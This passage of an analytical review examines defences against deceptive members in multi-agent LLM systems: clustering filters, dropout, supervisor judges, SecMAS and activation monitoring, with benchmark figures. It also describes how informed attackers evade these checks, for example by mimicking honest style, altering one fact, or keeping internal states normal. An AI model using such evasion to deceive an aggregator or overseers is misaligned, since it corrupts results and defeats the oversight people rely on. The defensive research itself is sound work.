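| Llama 70B, promoter | 97% | 83% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 88% | 98% |

(The honest scores for each aggregator differ, probably because they come from different runs.)

In the worst case, the deceptive member lowered the system's score by 48 points. Cluster and Filter recovered 38 of them, Dropout and Cluster 36, Dropout and Vote 17, and Cluster and Prompt 11. The defences ranked in the same order in the other three cases, apart from ties.

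Cluster and Filter scored 82%, seven points below perfect removal, so it sometimes deleted an honest text. When the filter deletes the opposer, the aggregator should be right about 89.4% of the time. When it deletes an honest text, accuracy is probably no higher than the 44.3% without a defense. The filter therefore found the opposer on roughly 84% to 92% of the questions, compared with 33% for a random choice.

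The paper doesn't explain why Dropout and Cluster did so much better than Dropout and Vote, though both start from the same seven answers. If the groups matched the quiz options exactly, the larger group would contain the winning option and the two methods would agree. The groups must therefore depend on more than the chosen option, or the final merge must correct some mistakes. Cluster and Filter did at least as well with an eighth of the aggregator calls, so these results give a developer little reason to use dropout.

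Cluster and Prompt may have done badly because of its prompt's wording. The prompt lists the groups but includes no instruction to distrust the smaller one, so the aggregator could treat them as two points of view to balance.

On AlpacaEval, the team tested the two defenses that delete texts, with Llama 405B as the deceptive member:

| System | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
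| All honest | 49.2% | 60.2% |
| One deceptive member, no defense | 37.9% | 48.1% |
| Dropout and Cluster | 50.1% | 59.8% |
| Cluster and Filter | 50.2% | 58.7% |

Both defenses recovered the whole loss. Their one-point lead over the honest system in the length-controlled scores is within the margin of error. The paper states that only these two suit open questions, but its appendix contains an AlpacaEval prompt for another defense, Cluster and Prompt, but no score for it.

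These are good results for a simple method, but the deceptive texts may have been unusually easy to find. In the reading tests of the defences, the deceptive member received no references, while the honest members of the second layer had all read the same three explanations. The honest texts therefore probably shared wording that the deceptive text lacked, and the filter may have detected this difference instead of the deception. On AlpacaEval the deceptive member did read the references, but it attacked them openly, as in the cactus example, and such attacks would make any text stand out.

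All the tests also had a single deceptive member in the second layer. Three opposers in the first layer had lowered accuracy to 23.2% even though every second-layer member was honest. A filter just before the aggregator would then have no deceptive member to remove, only honest ones that may have adopted the opposers' error. A developer could also filter after the first layer, but this would delete more texts.

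### The cost when every member is honest

With two groups, k-means has to divide three different texts into a pair and a single text. Cluster and Filter sets no minimum distance for deleting the single text, so it deletes one reference for every question, even if all three are honest. In the one-coordinate example, moving the third text from 9 to 3 would bring all three close together, but the method would still separate the text at 0 and delete it.

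The paper does not report testing the defenses on an honest system. Such a test would be easy to add because Wolf and colleagues' published code applies a defense to references saved from an earlier run. The existing results suggest that the defenses would lower an honest system's scores only slightly on these two tests. In the worst case for the reading test, the two honest texts left after removal scored 3.4 points lower than three did. On AlpacaEval, the filtered system did as well as the honest one.

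Even a small cost matters if bad members are rare, since the developer pays it on every other question. If a defense loses c points when all the members are honest and gains g points when one is deceptive, it pays off only if the share of questions with a deceptive member is above

c / (c + g)

With a loss of 3.4 points and a gain of 38, the threshold is about 8% of questions. A milder attack leaves less to recover, so the threshold would be higher.

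Deleting an honest text can lower the score by far more than 3.4 points when the members don't all know the right answer in advance. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied a system in which specialists with different evidence send short texts and their internal states to a coordinator, which combines the evidence. Removing one essential specialist made 10 of 21 right answers wrong. Brito and Baquero also point out that an honest specialist may be an outlier because it saw evidence that the others didn't, in which case a filter that removes outliers would delete a text the coordinator needs.

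Defences also increase running time. *MAS-Shield* (2025) reports that, in a six-agent system with no malicious agents, a majority-voting defence added 48% to the running time and the paper's own defence added about 14%. The paper's defence added 25.6% when the system was under attack.

### When the minority is right

Cluster and Filter can do harm if two of the three references are deceptive and argue for the same answer. The filter then keeps those two as the larger group and deletes the only honest text, so the aggregator reads only deceptive text. Without the defense, it would also have read one true explanation. The dropout methods are also weak here, because only one of the seven selections is free of deceptive text. Wolf and colleagues expect dropout to work only if fewer than half of the members in the last full layer are deceptive.

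Yang and colleagues found that several malicious models do more harm when they misbehave in the same way than when their behavior varies. They tested this in a router and a debate, both without any defense. A majority filter would probably make the problem worse, because it keeps a group of matching texts.

A wrong majority can form with only one attacker, or with none. If one member is deceptive and an honest member makes the same mistake, the two wrong texts may land in the same cluster. In the example of the $80 coat, two of the three honest proposers were wrong, so Cluster and Filter would probably delete the correct calculation before the aggregator could check it. Filtering therefore loses one of the main advantages that merging has over voting.

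The filter may also remove members that make a group more robust. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), a group of Llama-3.1-70B models debated hard mathematics problems. They abandoned 13.6% of their initially correct answers without a malicious member and 30.8% with one. When an honest model from another family replaced one of the honest Llamas, the rate fell to 6.1%, even with the malicious member still present. The replacement's own skill might explain part of the improvement. But if its texts also look different from the others, a filter based on similarity would tend to delete them.

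The filter can also keep a false text because it resembles the true ones. Suppose D copies an honest answer about Venus but changes the surface temperature from 465 °C to 365 °C. The two texts would have almost the same embedding, because an embedding reflects the subject, wording and style of the whole text, which one digit hardly changes. The filter would keep both and delete the third reference, perhaps just because it was longer.

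*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) tests attacks of this kind, in which the malicious input copies the format and style of a harmless one and differs only in its aim and its false information. The paper's defense, AcMAS, monitors a model's internal activations instead of its text. When it detects a malicious pattern, it adjusts those activations and has the model rewrite its response. AcMAS needs full access to the model, so an operator could use it with open models but not with closed commercial ones.

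Another option is to repair a suspicious text instead of deleting it, so that an honest member flagged by mistake still contributes. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) divides existing methods into those that discard a suspected member's message and those that have a language model correct the false parts. But the repairing model has to identify which parts are false, which is the same problem the aggregator had.

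### Votes and outside supervisors

The defenses so far judge a text by its resemblance to others. Yang and colleagues instead had models judge the answers in their routers, debates and feedback systems. They compared two approaches:

- Without a supervisor, the members of a debate or feedback system first voted on which of them looked suspicious and excluded those models. For the two routers, which have no discussion, the team used a second-choice model as a backup.
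- With a supervisor, a model outside the group scored every member's first answer and disabled the lowest scorer before the members began to work together. The supervisor was either a general language model acting as a judge or a reward model.

The abstract reports that these methods recovered 95.3% of the original performance on average. The introduction gives 96.8% because that figure covers only the methods with a supervisor.

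"Recovered" is a generous measure here because it means the defended score as a share of the original score, not the share of the loss that the defense reversed. A router that scored 56.8% with good models and 54.1% with a malicious model and a defense counts as 95.2% recovered. An undefended system that lost only 5% of its score would get about the same figure.

The next table therefore includes the undefended systems. The averages are calculated from the published scores on five benchmarks and two kinds of malicious model, with any result above the original counted as 100%. Their mean across the three defenses is within half a point of the published 95.3%.

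| Systems | No defense | Without a supervisor | Judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routers | 76% | 88% | 97% | 96% |
| Debate and feedback | 91% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Supervisors did better than an internal vote only in the routers. In debate and feedback, which are closer to an MoA because the members read each other's texts, the vote did just as well as the supervisors. These systems also lost less to begin with, keeping 91% of their score without a defence.

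Safety was harder to restore. On CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it shouldn't fulfil, recovery averaged 89.2% and was about 75% in the worst case.

The malicious models in this test were also relatively easy to catch. One was the nearly broken steered model. The other had learned from reversed rewards from the same Skywork reward model that later served as a supervisor, so it was trained to write answers that this supervisor scores badly. The team didn't try the defenses on the models fine-tuned on wrong answers, which had done the most damage in debate and feedback.

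The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was the same base model as the members, so a supervisor may not need to be stronger than the models it supervises, at least if the bad answers are obvious. But a judge built from the same model probably has the same gaps in its knowledge, and would miss falsehoods that the members also fail to detect.

A supervisor is also another component that must be trusted. If an attacker controls it, or learns what kind of answer it scores highly, the supervisor may disable an honest member for every question and keep the deceptive one. Feuer and colleagues found that tone can sway a judge more than facts do. A rule that always disables the lowest-scoring member also removes an honest member if none are malicious, and leaves at least one malicious member in place if there are two.

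Several supervisors would be safer than one. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses the geometric median, as DecentLLMs does, to combine the scores of a panel of judges. With three judges, the result can withstand one corrupted judge but not two, so the developer still has to trust a majority of them.

### Attackers who know the defense

None of the deceptive members in these experiments adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew a system used Cluster and Filter could write a false answer in the style of the honest ones, and one who knew which supervisor it used could practise on a copy.

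*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* includes such attackers. Wang and colleagues at Duke University (not the Wang of the original MoA paper) propose a rule called SecMAS, which also uses embeddings but doesn't divide the texts into groups. Suppose there are m answers, of which at most f are malicious. For each answer, SecMAS finds the m − f − 2 answers most similar to it and adds up the similarities. It then returns the answer with the highest total, without changing it.

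With ten answers and at most two malicious ones, each answer has six neighbors. Even if two attackers send identical texts, five of the six neighbors of each text are honest answers. A malicious answer therefore has to resemble the honest ones to get a high total.

The Duke team tested the rule on 500 tasks in areas such as finance, health care and news. Two of the ten agents in one group were malicious, and the attackers refined their answers over as many as 15 rounds on a copy of the system. They often succeeded against a manager model that summarized all ten answers, the closest match to an MoA's aggregator, even without knowing the rule, the manager's model or the honest answers. In the news tasks, they caused a wrong result 61% of the time and the specific one they wanted 49% of the time. With SecMAS, attacks almost never succeeded, even when the attackers knew the rule and could read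 the honest answers.

This is the best evidence so far that a similarity rule can withstand an informed attacker, but it doesn't carry over to a 3-3-1 system. With three references and one possible deceiver, m − f − 2 is zero, so the rule counts no neighbors for any answer and every total is the same. The rule needs at least four references. It also returns a single answer, so a developer who used it in place of the aggregator would lose the benefits of merging answers.

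The test also left out the most difficult kind of lie. When the attackers aimed for a particular wrong result, it was one that differed substantially from the right answer. The paper's mathematical guarantee has the same gap. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. If every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − ε to the right answer, the chosen answer has a similarity above

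1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1))

For ten answers and two attackers, C² is about 10.2. If the honest answers all have similarity scores above 0.98, the chosen answer is only guaranteed a score of about 0.80, and if they are above 0.90, the guarantee falls to roughly zero. A reply with one false temperature could easily be more than 0.80 similar to the right one. The rule therefore limits how far an attacker can move the answer from the honest ones, but a small change can still make it false.

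Other filters have failed against attackers who knew about them. Brito and Baquero tested a check that rejected internal states of unusual size. The check worked against crude attacks, but an attacker with full access to the coordinator's model could keep the size normal. On 100 questions that require facts from several documents, this attack lowered the share of exactly right answers from 47% to 16%, and the check rejected none of the malicious states. A filter trained to detect bad states did no better than deleting the same number of states at random.

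The defence that worked in that study was a digital seal on each specialist's message, which shows whether the message was changed on its way to the coordinator. The system accepted all 774 untouched messages and rejected all 295 altered ones. But the seal only proves who sent a message and that it arrived intact, so a deceptive specialist can seal its own false message and the coordinator will accept it.
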